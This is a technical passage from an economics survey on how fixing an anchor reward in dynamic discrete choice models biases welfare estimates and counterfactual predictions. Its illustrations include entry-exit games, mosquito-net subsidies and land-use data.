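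Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a general condition for the estimated change in value to be right whatever the anchor error. It covers policies that turn the old rewards of each action into H_a r_a + g_a and leave the options and the discount factor alone. The condition has two parts:

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_0 for every action a other than the anchor, and
H_0 = (I − βP̃_0)(I − βP_0)^(−1).

The first part is the condition for correct behaviour. The second follows from the formula for V. Before the change, the value is off by (I − βP_0)^(−1) δ. The policy changes the error in the anchor reward from δ to H_0 δ, so after the change the value is off by (I − βP̃_0)^(−1) H_0 δ. The two errors cancel for every δ only if the second part holds.

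If the policy leaves the anchor action's transitions unchanged, the second part reduces to H_0 = I. The policy may then add known amounts to the anchor's rewards but may not scale or mix them. For example, scaling all rewards by 0.9 violates this requirement because it makes H_0 equal to 0.9I.

If all transitions stay the same, the two parts together require H_a = I for every action, because putting H_0 = I into the first part gives H_a A_a = A_a. Known additions are then the only changes of this type whose welfare effects don't depend on the anchor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues likewise conclude that the welfare effects of a percentage change are independent of the anchor only if the percentage is zero.

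### When the environment changes

If a policy changes only the transitions, every H matrix is the identity matrix, and the second part requires P̃_0 = P_0. The first part then requires P̃_a = P_a for every other action. So when the analyst lets rewards vary freely between states, the welfare effect of any change in transitions depends on the anchor, even if the predicted choices do not depend on it.

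Correct restrictions on the rewards can make the welfare estimate accurate despite a wrong anchor, as they did for predicted choices. In the experiment that made all three levels of demand equally likely, Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same gains under the true model and both wrong ones. An outsider gains 0.542 at high demand, 1.347 at medium and 2.530 at low, and an incumbent gains 0.468, 1.350 and 1.808. They prove that the gains are the same in general when the policy changes only outside conditions or the measured part of rewards, such as profit on sales, and the model has the right form.

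An anchor error that is the same number c in every state does not affect predicted choices, but it does bias the measured welfare effect of a change in the discount factor β. The error shifts values by 20c when β is 0.95 and by 10c when β is 0.90, so the estimated welfare effect of lowering β from 0.95 to 0.90 is off by −10c.

When a residual reward also distorts behaviour, the welfare error equals what that false reward would be worth to the firm. In the example, the licensing rule lets only half of all entry attempts succeed, and an outsider facing medium demand loses 33.7. If the scrap value is assumed to be zero, the estimated loss is only 5.3, because the model includes a false reward of 4.75 for each entry attempt. If the fixed cost is assumed to be zero, the estimated loss is 39.4, the same as for a permanent ban, because the model predicts that firms stop trying to enter.

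### Comparing people in different situations

Suppose an official wants to help whichever firms are worse off. The difference in estimated value between two states is

V̂(s) − V̂(s′) = V(s) − V(s′) + Φ(s) − Φ(s′).

An incumbent's true value exceeds an outsider's by 9.6 at medium demand and 8.7 at low demand. If the analyst assumes a zero scrap value, the incumbent appears to be worth less than the outsider, by 0.4 at medium demand and 1.3 at low demand, so the official would help the wrong firms. Assuming a zero fixed cost preserves the ranking but raises the measured gap at medium demand from 9.6 to 119.6.

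The official could still find out who gains more from a flat subsidy, because the gain in each state is right.

Comparing groups of people raises the same problem, which is harder to notice when the groups differ in something that never changes. Chernozhukov, Newey and Semenova (2019), in *Welfare Analysis in Dynamic Models*, developed methods for estimating average welfare and applied them to 57 village school teachers in Rajasthan, India, who earned a bonus of 50 rupees for each day they worked beyond the tenth in a month. The researchers compared teachers who scored 30 or less on a test before they began teaching with those who scored 40 or more. The low scorers' estimated welfare was 3 to 12 rupees per period lower in all four versions of the model. In one version, the averages were 176 for low scorers and 186 for high scorers. The researchers suggest that policymakers might consider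 a minimum test score or a bonus that depends on skill.

This comparison relies on an anchor, the assumption that working brings every teacher only the bonus, if one is due. The reward from a day off can vary with the test score. But high scorers might find a remote posting less satisfying than low scorers do, by some amount x every day, whether or not they work. Subtracting x from both of their rewards wouldn't change their attendance, because a teacher can't change a past test score, but it would reduce their welfare by x in every period. The attendance records are consistent with an x large enough to reverse the ranking. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that the data identify the rewards once the analyst has specified their form, and the reliability of the comparison depends on the assumption about the reward from working.

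Differences of this kind matter only when the analyst asks which group is better off. They cause no error in predicting how attendance responds to a bonus or in measuring how much each group gains from one.

### Averages over a changing population

Governments often want a single figure for a policy's effect on average welfare. Let μ(s) be the share of firms in state s in the long run without the policy, and μ̃(s) the share with it. The change in average value is then off by

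Σ_s [μ̃(s) − μ(s)] Φ(s).

This error can arise even when the estimated welfare change in every state is right. The choice probabilities reported by Kalouptsidi and colleagues imply that the flat entry subsidy lowers the long-run share of incumbents from 66.8% to 65.9%, because incumbents leave more readily. This shift adds about 0.09 to the estimated welfare change if the anchor gives incumbents a potential of −10, and subtracts about 1.01 if it gives them a potential of 110.

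Chernozhukov and colleagues propose splitting such a change into two parts. The direct part is the change in value averaged over the old population. The indirect part comes from the shift in the population, with each state valued as it is under the policy. For the flat subsidy, the split gives the following figures.

| | True | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct part | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
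| Indirect part | −0.11 | −0.02 | −1.12 |
| Change in average value | 4.94 | 5.03 | 3.93 |

The whole error is in the indirect part. If the analyst assumes a zero fixed cost, that part is ten times too large and the total is about 20% too small. For a policy that starts today, there is a good case for reporting only the direct part, because the firms affected on the first day are spread across states as they were before, and each firm's value already includes the effects of its own later moves. The total instead measures how the average firm in the new long run compares with the average firm in the old one.

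Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that an analyst can calculate average welfare in a stable population without estimating the value function, by dividing the average reward per period, including shocks, by 1 − β. This takes less computation, but a wrong anchor still causes the same error. Let P be the transition matrix under observed behaviour. The average error in the rewards that firms receive is μ(I − βP)Φ, which equals (1 − β)μΦ because μP = μ in a stable population. Dividing by 1 − β gives an error in average welfare of μΦ, the average potential, as before.

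### Percentage changes

The flat subsidy raises the value of an incumbent facing medium demand by 4.727 under every anchor. That is 9.6% of the incumbent's value before the subsidy in the true model, 12.1% with a zero scrap value and 3.0% with a zero fixed cost. If the shocks have a mean of 0.577 instead of zero, the true figure becomes 7.8%. An analyst who uses the logarithms of the choice probabilities as rewards can't calculate a percentage, because every value before the subsidy is then zero. With a low enough anchor reward, the value would be negative and a gain would appear as a percentage loss.

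Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares percentage changes in welfare to percentage changes in temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. The warming is the same, but the percentage depends on the scale's zero point.

The same problem exists in static models, where people often regard a zero reward for the outside option as harmless. Economists measure how much shoppers benefit from the products on sale by *consumer surplus*, which is their expected utility converted into money. In the standard logit model it is

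CS = (1/α) log Σ_j exp(u_j) + C,

where u_j is the average utility of option j, α is the utility of an extra dollar and C is an unknown constant. The sum includes the option of buying nothing, whose utility the analyst usually sets to zero.

Suppose a yoghurt has a utility of 1 after accounting for its price, buying nothing has a utility of 0, and α is 2. Without C, the surplus is $0.66. A price cut of 50 cents raises the yoghurt's utility to 2 and the surplus to $1.06, a gain of $0.41, or 62%. Now suppose buying nothing is really worth 3, and the yoghurt is also worth 3 more. Shoppers make the same choices, and the price cut is still worth $0.41 to them, but it raises the surplus by only 19%, from $2.16 to $2.56.

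Gao shows that the change in welfare, measured in money, remains correct because C and any shift common to all the options cancel in the subtraction. A change in the units of utility also cancels, because it changes α in the same proportion. The same isn't true of welfare levels or percentage changes. Gao adds that the result for money-valued changes relies on the simple logit formula. When tastes differ between shoppers and the analyst models this with random coefficients, the units of utility may not cancel without further assumptions.

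An analyst who wants a relative figure can instead divide by something observable. For example, the gain from a subsidy per dollar the government spends on it doesn't depend on the zero point, as long as the gain and its conversion into dollars are correct.

### Comparing decision rules with log choice probabilities

Some welfare questions concern a prescribed way of behaving. For example, a hospital may want to know how well doctors would do by their own standards if they all followed a certain treatment guideline. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that, in the observed environment, an analyst can answer such questions without an anchor by using log p(a|s) as the reward.

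To see why, rearrange the identity for V as

log p(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + β Σ_s′ P_a(s,s′) V(s′).

The expected sum of these rewards under a decision rule, discounted by β, equals the expected discounted sum of true rewards under that rule minus V(s_0), because the values of later states cancel. Since V(s_0) is the same for every rule, the difference in total rewards between two rules equals the true difference.

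The values of later states cancel only if the analyst evaluates the rules with the discount factor β and the transitions that shaped the observed choices. Under another discount factor β̃, the total contains the extra term (β − β̃) Σ_t β̃^t E[V(s_{t+1})], which depends on which states the rule leads to. New transitions have a similar effect, because the log probabilities contain the expected value of the next state under the old transitions.

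In the entry and exit example, suppose an outsider facing medium demand can follow one of two rules. Under the first, it enters this year, leaves next year and then stays out, and under the second, it never enters. The table gives the advantage of the first rule, calculated from the true rewards and from the log probabilities.

| Conditions | True rewards | Log probabilities as rewards |
|---|---|---|
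| As observed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β falls to 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Half of entry attempts succeed | −4.25 | 1.22 |

Under the licensing rule, trying to enter loses 4.25 on average, but the log probabilities make it look like the better choice. They are high for entry because entry always led to a valuable position before the rule, and they don't fall when it no longer always does.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* applies the method to two well-known studies. The first concerns employed people with an acute illness, who decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The data cover 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 US survey. In a counterfactual where nobody can see a doctor in the first three days, with a discount factor of 0.95, the expected discounted number of visits falls by 0.225 and the value of the patients'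 decision rule rises by 0.379. The second study concerns contraceptive choices by 2,104 couples. Removing the option of sterilisation raises the value of the couples' decision rule by 0.385 and has little effect on births.

People appear to gain from losing an option because this measure includes only the rewards r(s,a) and leaves out the private shocks. A patient who sees a doctor despite a low average reward for doing so usually has a private reason, such as unusually bad symptoms. The measure leaves out that reason, so keeping the patient at home looks like an improvement. The value V includes the shocks, and it cannot rise when people lose an option. The analyst can estimate either measure without knowing the anchor reward, but only V is suitable for judging whether patients are better off by their own standards.

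The researchers in the illness study also repeated the calculation with an anchor, setting the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. With this anchor, the value of the patients' rule was −1.308 without the restriction and −0.919 with it. These levels depend on the anchor, but the difference between them does not. The difference is 0.389, which matches the earlier 0.379 apart from estimation error.

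## When decision makers react to one another

If a single firm receives a grant of a known amount, the analyst predicts its response correctly under any anchor. If the firm has a rival, the grant also changes the rival's behaviour, which is part of the firm's environment. The analyst then has to predict the response to a change in transitions as well as rewards, so a wrong anchor can leave a residual reward.

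### Two firms and a higher entry cost

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, demonstrated the problem with a game between two identical firms. Each year the firms decide at the same time whether to be active. The state records which firms were active last year, and each firm also has normally distributed private shocks. In equilibrium, each firm's decision rule depends only on the current state and is the best reply to the other's rule. The researchers considered only equilibria in which both firms use the same rule.

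In the true model, entry costs 0.2 and the scrap value is 0.1. An active firm earns 1.2 a year if it is alone and loses 1.2 if its rival is active too. A firm's reward could depend on its own action, its rival's action and what each did last year, so there are 16 combinations to assign rewards to. A symmetric equilibrium gives only four independent choice probabilities, so the analyst has to add twelve restrictions. The wrong model sets the reward to zero unless both firms are active, and it fits the choices exactly.

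They then raised the entry cost by 0.25 for both firms. The table gives the probability that a firm is active.

| Firm last year | Rival last year | Before | After, rival's behaviour held fixed (both models) | New equilibrium, true model | New equilibrium, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 57.6% | 52.7% | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| Inactive | Active | 30.5% | 25.7% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
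| Active | Inactive | 84.2% | 87.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% |
| Active | Active | 59.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |

As long as the rival doesn't react, the two models make the same predictions, because each firm faces a single-agent problem with a known addition to its rewards. Once both firms adjust, the models predict opposite directions for some effects. In the true model, a higher entry cost makes entry more likely when both firms are out, because a firm that enters alone has a better chance of staying alone. In the wrong model, a firm earns most when it is active alongside a rival that has just entered, so being alone is less attractive and entry falls.

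Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that predictions in dynamic games generally depend on the restrictions used to estimate the rewards. Unlike with a single firm, the analyst also can't check a planned simulation in advance, because the check requires the transitions after the change. Those depend on the rival's new behaviour, so the analyst has to solve for the new equilibrium first.

The example shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. The wrong model misstates the scrap value and also assumes that a firm alone in the market earns zero profit. If the analyst had set only the scrap value to zero and estimated the other parameters, the estimated entry cost would have been 0.1 and estimated profits would have been slightly too low, but the predicted equilibrium would have been correct.

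### A rival for the entry and exit example

Suppose the firm in the earlier example has an identical rival, and the analyst knows from price and quantity data how competition affects profit on sales. The true scrap value is 10 whatever the rival does, but the analyst sets it to zero. The potential then depends only on whether the firm itself was active last year, so a change in the rival's behaviour leaves no residual reward, just as a change in demand left none. The analyst therefore correctly predicts each firm's best reply to every decision rule of its rival. Because an equilibrium is a pair of best replies, the wrong model has the same equilibria as the true one. The same is true if the analyst sets a constant fixed cost to zero.

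Now suppose the scrap value depends on the rival. A firm that leaves gets 10 if its rival was active last year, since the rival may want to buy the site, but only 8 if the rival had already left. An incumbent's potential is then −10 or −8. If the rival is active this year with probability q, a firm that is active can expect a potential of −8 − 2q next year. When a policy changes that probability to q̃, the residual reward on being active is

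0.95 × [(−8 − 2q̃) − (−8 − 2q)] = −1.9(q̃ − q).

The following figures are a new calculation to show how much this can matter. They are not from Kalouptsidi and colleagues. Leave out changes in demand, and suppose both firms are outsiders. The government offers one of them 0.9 if it enters this year, and from next year both firms follow their old decision rules again. Entry costs 9. Being inside the market next year is worth 11 more than being outside if the rival is out, and 10 more if the rival is in. (These values are consistent with an equilibrium in which an incumbent earns about 2.3 a year alone and loses about 0.8 when an established rival stays active.) Without the grant, the advantage of entering over staying out is

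true model: −9 + 0.95 × (11 − q),
scrap value set to 0: −0.09 + 0.95 × 3(1 − q).

In the second line, −0.09 is the estimated reward from entering. The 3 is the estimated value of being inside if the rival is out, which is 11 minus the missing scrap value of 8. If the rival is in, the estimated value is 10 − 10 = 0. Both lines equal 0.80 at the observed entry probability of 68.9%, but a change in the rival's behaviour has three times as much effect in the second line as in the first.

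| Probability of entering | Before | True response | Predicted with scrap value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with the grant, rival's behaviour held fixed | 68.9% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Firm with the grant, in equilibrium | 68.9% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| Rival without the grant, in equilibrium | 68.9% | 65.6% | 55.7% |

The grant lowers the rival's chance of entering by 3 percentage points, but the analyst predicts a fall of 13. More competition reduces the rival's profits but also makes the rival's site easier to sell. The analyst leaves out the sale and so exaggerates how much one firm's entry deters the other. Each version of this one-year game has only one equilibrium, so the gap between the two figures comes entirely from the rewards.

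### What choices reveal about a rival's effect

The estimated entry reward of −0.09 is an average of two figures, weighted by how often the rival enters. Adding the discounted missing scrap value to the true reward gives −1.4 for a firm that enters alone and 0.5 for one that enters alongside its rival. If the analyst had used these two figures separately, the errors would cancel whatever the rival did, and the predicted equilibrium would be right. But the firm chooses before it knows what its rival will do, so its choices reflect only the average. An analyst would also have little reason to think that the cost of entering depends on what another firm does at the same time.

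*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) treats this averaging as a problem separate from the potential. Suppose a firm earns 8 when its rival is inactive and loses 4 when the rival is active. If the rival is active half the time, the firm's average reward is 2, the same as for a firm that earns 2 regardless of the rival. If a policy makes the rival active 80% of the time, the first firm's average falls to −1.6, while the second firm's stays at 2.

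Liu and Lin work out how much variation an analyst needs to recover a firm's rewards up to a constant when the discount factor is known and the rewards can depend freely on the state and both firms' actions. The analyst must observe the firm under at least two sets of transition probabilities, with its rewards unchanged. The analyst must also observe it facing at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) different rival decision rules, rounded up, where M is the number of states and B is the number of actions open to the rival. With four states and two rival actions, the minimum is three rules. Extra rival decision rules don't make up for too few sets of transition probabilities, or the reverse.

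Having enough different rules may not help much if the rules are nearly alike. Liu and Lin examined American Airlines' decisions on 241 US routes where Southwest also appears. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so the data provide little evidence of what American would do without it. The best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's rewards had an interval of plausible values 52.7 logit units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. They estimate that narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

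A game can also have several equilibria for the same rewards. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, describe this as typical of the models that economists estimate. Even an analyst who knew every reward exactly might not know which equilibrium the firms would reach after a policy change. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, therefore allow for uncertainty about both the rewards and the equilibrium, and report a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction.

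### When other people's choices affect the outside option

Reactions between people can also undermine the anchor in static models, where nobody looks ahead. Setting the utility of buying nothing to zero doesn't bias the estimated change in welfare in these models as long as the policy doesn't change that utility. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2022) shows that it can bias the estimate when people who don't buy are affected by how many others do.

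They study insecticide-treated mosquito nets, which protect against malaria. Let m be the share of households in a village that buy a net. Suppose m adds γ_1 m to the utility of buying and γ_0 m to the utility of not buying. A household compares the two utilities, so its choices reveal only the difference γ = γ_1 − γ_0. In the Kenyan data γ is positive, so households are more likely to buy when their neighbours do.

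There are several possible reasons. People may want to do what their neighbours do, or learn from them that nets work, which makes buying more attractive. They may also fear that their neighbours' nets will drive mosquitoes towards anyone without one, which makes not buying worse. (Medical research suggests that nets actually reduce malaria for everyone, but what matters for the choice is what households believe.)

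Suppose γ is 2 and a subsidy raises the share of buyers from 10% to 30%. If the whole effect comes from conformity or learning, the value of buying rises by 0.4 and a household without a net loses nothing. If it comes entirely from fear of mosquitoes, the value of buying stays the same and a household without a net is 0.4 worse off. The advantage of buying rises by 0.4 in both cases, so demand is the same.

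An analyst who sets the utility of not buying to zero assumes that γ_0 is zero. The anchor error is then −γ_0 m, which changes with m. If the subsidy raises the share from m to m̃, then in units of utility

estimated change in welfare = true change − γ_0(m̃ − m).

When γ_0 is negative, the analyst overstates the welfare change of every household, whether or not it buys a net. Predicted demand is still correct, because it depends only on γ. Gao cites this as an example of a normalisation that is no longer harmless because the policy changes the utility of the outside option.

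Bhattacharya and colleagues applied their method to a 2007 experiment in eleven villages in western Kenya that gave households vouchers for a net at randomly assigned prices between 0 and 300 Kenyan shillings (about $5.50). They simulated a subsidy that cuts the price from 250 to 50 shillings for households with wealth below 8,000 shillings, about 27% of households, while everyone else still pays 250.

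In a model without social effects, eligible households gain 52.6 shillings on average and the rest gain nothing, which averages about 14 shillings across all households. In the model with social effects, almost nobody buys a net at 250 shillings, and the subsidy raises the share of buyers to around 15% in most villages. Social effects alone roughly double demand among households that don't qualify, though from a very low level.

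The welfare estimates now depend on why households follow their neighbours. If they do so out of fear of mosquitoes, households that don't qualify can lose a great deal, because more of their neighbours have nets while they still face the full price. If the reason is conformity or learning, nobody loses, and the few who buy at full price gain a little. If households believe that their neighbours' nets protect them too, the gains could be larger, and the choice data place no upper limit on them. Across these possibilities, the researchers could not tell whether the subsidy would raise or lower total welfare.

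Setting the utility of not buying to zero would have hidden this uncertainty. If other people's nets never help a household without one, that choice assumes the most favourable case. The same problem arises with vouchers that let able children move to a selective school. If their departure lowers standards at the local school, the children who stay are worse off, but an analyst who sets the utility of staying to zero would count no loss for them.

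## A test with farmland data

In most examples so far, somebody chose the true rewards, so the errors from a wrong anchor were easy to measure. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also looked for such errors in real data on how American landowners use their fields. The true rewards there are unknown, but land has a market price, which the researchers used to check an anchor assumed in an earlier study.

### Crops or no crops

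Each year the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. The alternative, "no crops", covers fallow land, pasture, hay and unmanaged land. The owner controls one part of the state, k, which is the number of years the field has been out of crops, capped at 2. Planting resets k to 0. The state also includes fixed features of the field, such as its slope, and market conditions that no single farmer can influence.

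The data cover 515 US counties from 2010 to 2013, and 132 of them from 2008. About 15% of the land is in crops, and owners rarely change how they use a field. They replant 85% of the fields that had crops the year before. Between 27% and 43% of fields return to crops after one year out, depending on the year, but only 1.6% do after two years.

The reward for each action is an intercept, which depends on the action and on k, plus a slope times the measured return. Crop returns, calculated from yields, prices and operating costs, average $228 an acre. The intercepts contain whatever the returns leave out, such as the cost of clearing rough land or the benefit of resting the soil. As in the entry and exit example, the observed choices determine the slope but not the intercepts.

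The first estimator follows Scott's *Dynamic Discrete Choice Estimation of Agricultural Land Use* (2013) and sets the no-crop intercept to zero at every k, which makes "no crops" the anchor action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that there is little guidance on what these intercepts should be.

### Land prices in place of an anchor

An analyst needs the anchor only to calculate the value V of each state. Once V is known, the choice probabilities and transitions give the reward of every action, so the second estimator takes V from land prices. In *Supplement to “Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models”*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) first estimate how the price of an acre varies with k, the year and the features of the field. They then convert dollars into the model's units using how planting responds to crop returns. One unit, the scale of the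 private shocks, is worth $734, with a 95% confidence interval from $358 to $1,110.

Planting always leads to k = 0, so the reward for planting in state k, in dollars, is

price(k) + 734 log p(crops|k) − 0.95 × next year's price(0).

Subtracting the crop return leaves the planting intercepts, which together with the choice data determine the no-crop intercepts. The researchers deliberately used only the price information they needed to replace the anchor. Both estimators therefore use the same choice probabilities and slope, so any difference between them comes from the anchor.

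The method requires the price of a field to equal its value to the farmer who owns it, apart from random measurement error. That would hold in a competitive market with many similar buyers and sellers. If buyers differed a lot, or if each buyer and seller bargained over the price, the link between price and value would be different.

The researchers started with 91,198 farm sales between 2008 and 2013 and kept 24,643. They dropped land with buildings on it, land held by companies or trusts, sales within families, and sales at extreme prices. The remaining land sold for $7,940 an acre on average.

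### Two sets of estimates

The table gives the average intercepts in dollars per acre, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Action | Years out of crops | No-crop intercepts set to 0 | Land prices used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 0 | −722 (−1,350 to −542) | −1,229 (−2,700 to −804) |
| Crops | 1 | −2,584 (−5,500 to −1,740) | −1,119 (−4,020 to −284) |
| Crops | 2 or more | −5,071 (−11,060 to −3,340) | −4,530 (−10,037 to −2,940) |
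| No crops | 0 | 0 | −2,380 (−4,050 to −1,900) |
| No crops | 1 | 0 | 470 (−777 to 829) |
| No crops | 2 or more | 0 | −455 (−1,240 to −229) |

With land prices, the researchers could test the hypothesis that all three no-crop intercepts are zero, and they rejected it. They find the rejection reasonable because land that stays out of crops usually becomes pasture or hayfield, which costs money to prepare.

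The two columns also differ on fallow land. Owners are less likely to plant after a year out of crops than after a year in crops. If leaving a field unplanted always has an intercept of zero, the model can fit this pattern only if planting costs $1,862 an acre more after a fallow year. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider that implausible, since a year's rest lets soil nutrients recover. When the estimates use land prices, planting is $110 cheaper after a fallow year.

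The differences between the columns are those that a wrong anchor produces. If the land-price estimates are true, setting the no-crop intercepts to zero creates anchor errors of 2,380, −470 and 455 at k = 0, 1 and 2. A field that starts at k = 0 and is never planted again incurs the first two errors once each and the third every year after that, so the potential is 10,139 at k = 0, 8,167 at k = 1 and 9,092 at k = 2. Planting returns the field to k = 0, so the error in the planting reward is Φ(k) − 0.95 Φ(0), or 507, −1,465 and −540. Adding these errors to the planting intercepts in the second column gives the first column, apart from rounding.

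The columns also agree where they should. Suppose an owner will plant next year in any case and is deciding whether to plant a recently cropped field this year too. Either way the field ends up at k = 0. Leaving aside measured returns, planting this year is worth

no-crop intercepts set to 0: −722 − 0 + 0.95 × (−722 + 2,584) = 1,047,
land prices used: −1,229 + 2,380 + 0.95 × (−1,229 + 1,119) = 1,047.

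### Higher crop returns

The first counterfactual is a permanent 10% increase in crop returns. Its effect on cropland matters for policies such as farm subsidies and biofuel mandates. Both estimators give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so cropland grows by a little under 6%.

This prediction doesn't depend on the anchor because the analyst observes crop returns and can estimate the slope from choices. A 10% increase therefore adds a known amount to the reward for planting. The agreement illustrates the theory but isn't evidence that 0.57 is right, because the researchers built the second estimator to have the same slope as the first.

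Other assumptions do affect the elasticity. An earlier version of the study, *Identification of Counterfactuals and Payoffs in Dynamic Discrete Choice* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2015), also reported a third estimator, which let land prices influence the slope as well and gave an elasticity of 0.86. Scott, who allowed for unobserved differences between fields and used a different sample, found 0.3.

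### A fertiliser tax

Land that has rested for a year needs less fertiliser, so a tax on fertiliser should make it less attractive to plant the same field year after year. The researchers had no measure of how much fertiliser a fallow year saves, so they changed the reward for replanting by 10% of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. That benefit is the planting intercept at k = 1 minus the one at k = 0. The reported effect of the tax on long-run cropland is an increase (0.32) when the no-crop intercepts are zero, but a decrease (−0.16) when the estimates use land prices.

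Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the reversal by the estimated benefit of a fallow year. The benefit is positive when estimated with land prices, which makes the simulated policy a tax on replanting, but negative with a zero anchor, which makes the policy a subsidy. The general condition for a safe change in rewards fails here because the policy changes planting rewards by an amount that depends on the anchor. The potential falls by 1,972 between k = 0 and k = 1, which accounts for the whole difference between the two estimates of the benefit, $110 and −$1,862. A tax of a known dollar amount per acre would have given the same prediction under both estimators.

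The published account of this experiment contains two discrepancies. The first concerns the direction of the change. The printed formula is

new replanting intercept = old intercept + 0.1 × (planting intercept at k = 1 − planting intercept at k = 0).

Applied to the average estimates, this moves the reward for replanting the opposite way from the text.

| Dollars per acre | No-crop intercepts set to 0 | Land prices used |
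|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefit of a fallow year | −1,862 | 110 |
| Change in replanting reward, printed formula | −186 | +11 |
| Change in replanting reward, as the text describes it | +186 | −11 |
| Reported effect on cropland | 0.32 | −0.16 |

The plus sign is probably a misprint, because a minus sign would make the formula consistent with the text and with the signs of the results. But the plus sign also appears in the 2015 version and in the versions that Kalouptsidi and colleagues released in 2017 and 2020, and the supplement's account of the estimation doesn't make clear which sign is correct. The main finding holds with either sign, because the two estimators still simulate changes in opposite directions.

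The second discrepancy concerns units. According to a note to the results, the figures are percentage changes, which would make them 0.32% and −0.16%, but the text gives a 32% increase. All the versions contain this mismatch too. A rough comparison with the first counterfactual favours the 32% figure. There, an extra $23 an acre for planting raised cropland by almost 6%, so an extra $186 for replanting should raise it by far more than 0.32%. On the same scale, however, a tax of $11 would reduce cropland by 2% or 3%, which matches neither 0.16% nor 16%. Averages can hide large differences between fields, so this comparison is inconclusive and the size of both effects remains uncertain.

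### How much the land prices can prove

The study shows with real data that two anchors can lead to opposite predictions. It gives weaker evidence about which prediction is right, because the second estimator replaces an assumption about rewards with one about the land market. Rejecting the zero intercepts therefore means that either the intercepts are not zero or the assumptions about prices are wrong.

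Some errors in the prices would be harmless. Land near cities is more expensive, perhaps partly because someone may want to build on it. If the prospect of building adds the same amount to a field's price whatever its recent use, it shifts the rewards of both actions equally and doesn't change the predicted choices.

Errors that vary with k are more serious. Any error in the price difference between fields at k = 1 and k = 0 becomes an error in the estimated benefit of a fallow year, because the formula for the planting reward uses that difference. An error of $110 an acre, about 1.4% of the average price, would remove the benefit, and a slightly larger one would reverse the predicted effect of the tax. The confidence intervals for the two planting intercepts are thousands of dollars wide and overlap heavily. The researchers report no interval for the difference between the intercepts or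 for the effect of the tax.

Such an error could easily arise if fields differ in ways the data don't record. The price comparison is between different fields, and those that owners plant every year may have better soil. The researchers controlled for slope, altitude, soil type, county and distance to a city, among other things, but their price equation explains only 32% of the variation in the logarithm of price per acre.

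Kalouptsidi and colleagues also checked whether the fields that came up for sale were unusual. Owners sell only 1.4% to 2% of fields each year. The researchers judge the sold fields similar to the rest, and the share in crops is close, at 14.7% for sold fields and 13.6% for the others. But the sold fields are flatter and much lower, with an average elevation of 371 metres compared with 688 for the others. The researchers found almost no sign that owners change how they use land around the time of a sale.

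Lasting differences between fields also affect the estimates of switching costs, under either anchor. Many fields that have been out of crops for years are probably unsuitable for them. In a model without such differences, only a very high cost of returning to crops can account for how few fields return. Both estimators give a cost of more than half the average price of the land. The land-price estimates also imply that taking a field out of crops costs $2,380 an acre in the first year, which seems a lot for leaving it fallow. Kalouptsidi and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for unobserved differences could reduce the estimated switching costs.

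### Ship prices

The idea of estimating values from resale prices comes from *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014), which used sales of second-hand ships to estimate what a ship is worth to its owner in different market conditions. Analysts of entry and exit usually have to assume two rewards, but shipping has prices for both. The price of a new ship measures the cost of entry, and the price a demolition yard pays measures the scrap value.

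This is the shipping study mentioned earlier, which found that scrap values vary greatly with the state of the market. Fixing ships' scrap value at zero can therefore bias predictions even when a policy changes only how demand evolves.

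## Whether fixing the anchor is a harmless convention

Economists often call a zero anchor a *normalisation*, meaning a choice that doesn't affect the results, like measuring the height of mountains from sea level. Kang writes that the anchor is "a normalization, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any preferences after the analyst fixes the anchor. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki put the word in quotation marks, and Gao writes that in dynamic choice the usual normalisation of the outside option is "famously not free".

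### How the convention arose

*Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters* (Komarova, Sanches and colleagues, 2018) traces the need for a normalisation to McFadden's 1974 static choice model. In such a model, an analyst can set one option's payoff to zero in every state and still measure the differences between options correctly.

Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 showed that dynamic models, like static ones, need restrictions, and setting one action's reward to zero looked like the convention already used in static models. *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models* (Chou, 2016) explains the practice by this analogy and shows where the analogy fails. Fixing the anchor reward in a single state sets only the overall level of rewards and doesn't bias predictions. Setting it to zero in every state also assumes that it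 doesn't vary across states, which in the entry and exit example means making six assumptions instead of one.

Setting the scrap value to zero became so common that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's list of studies that do it includes earlier work by each of them. They observe that most authors describe the zero as a normalisation but don't work out how it affects the estimates.

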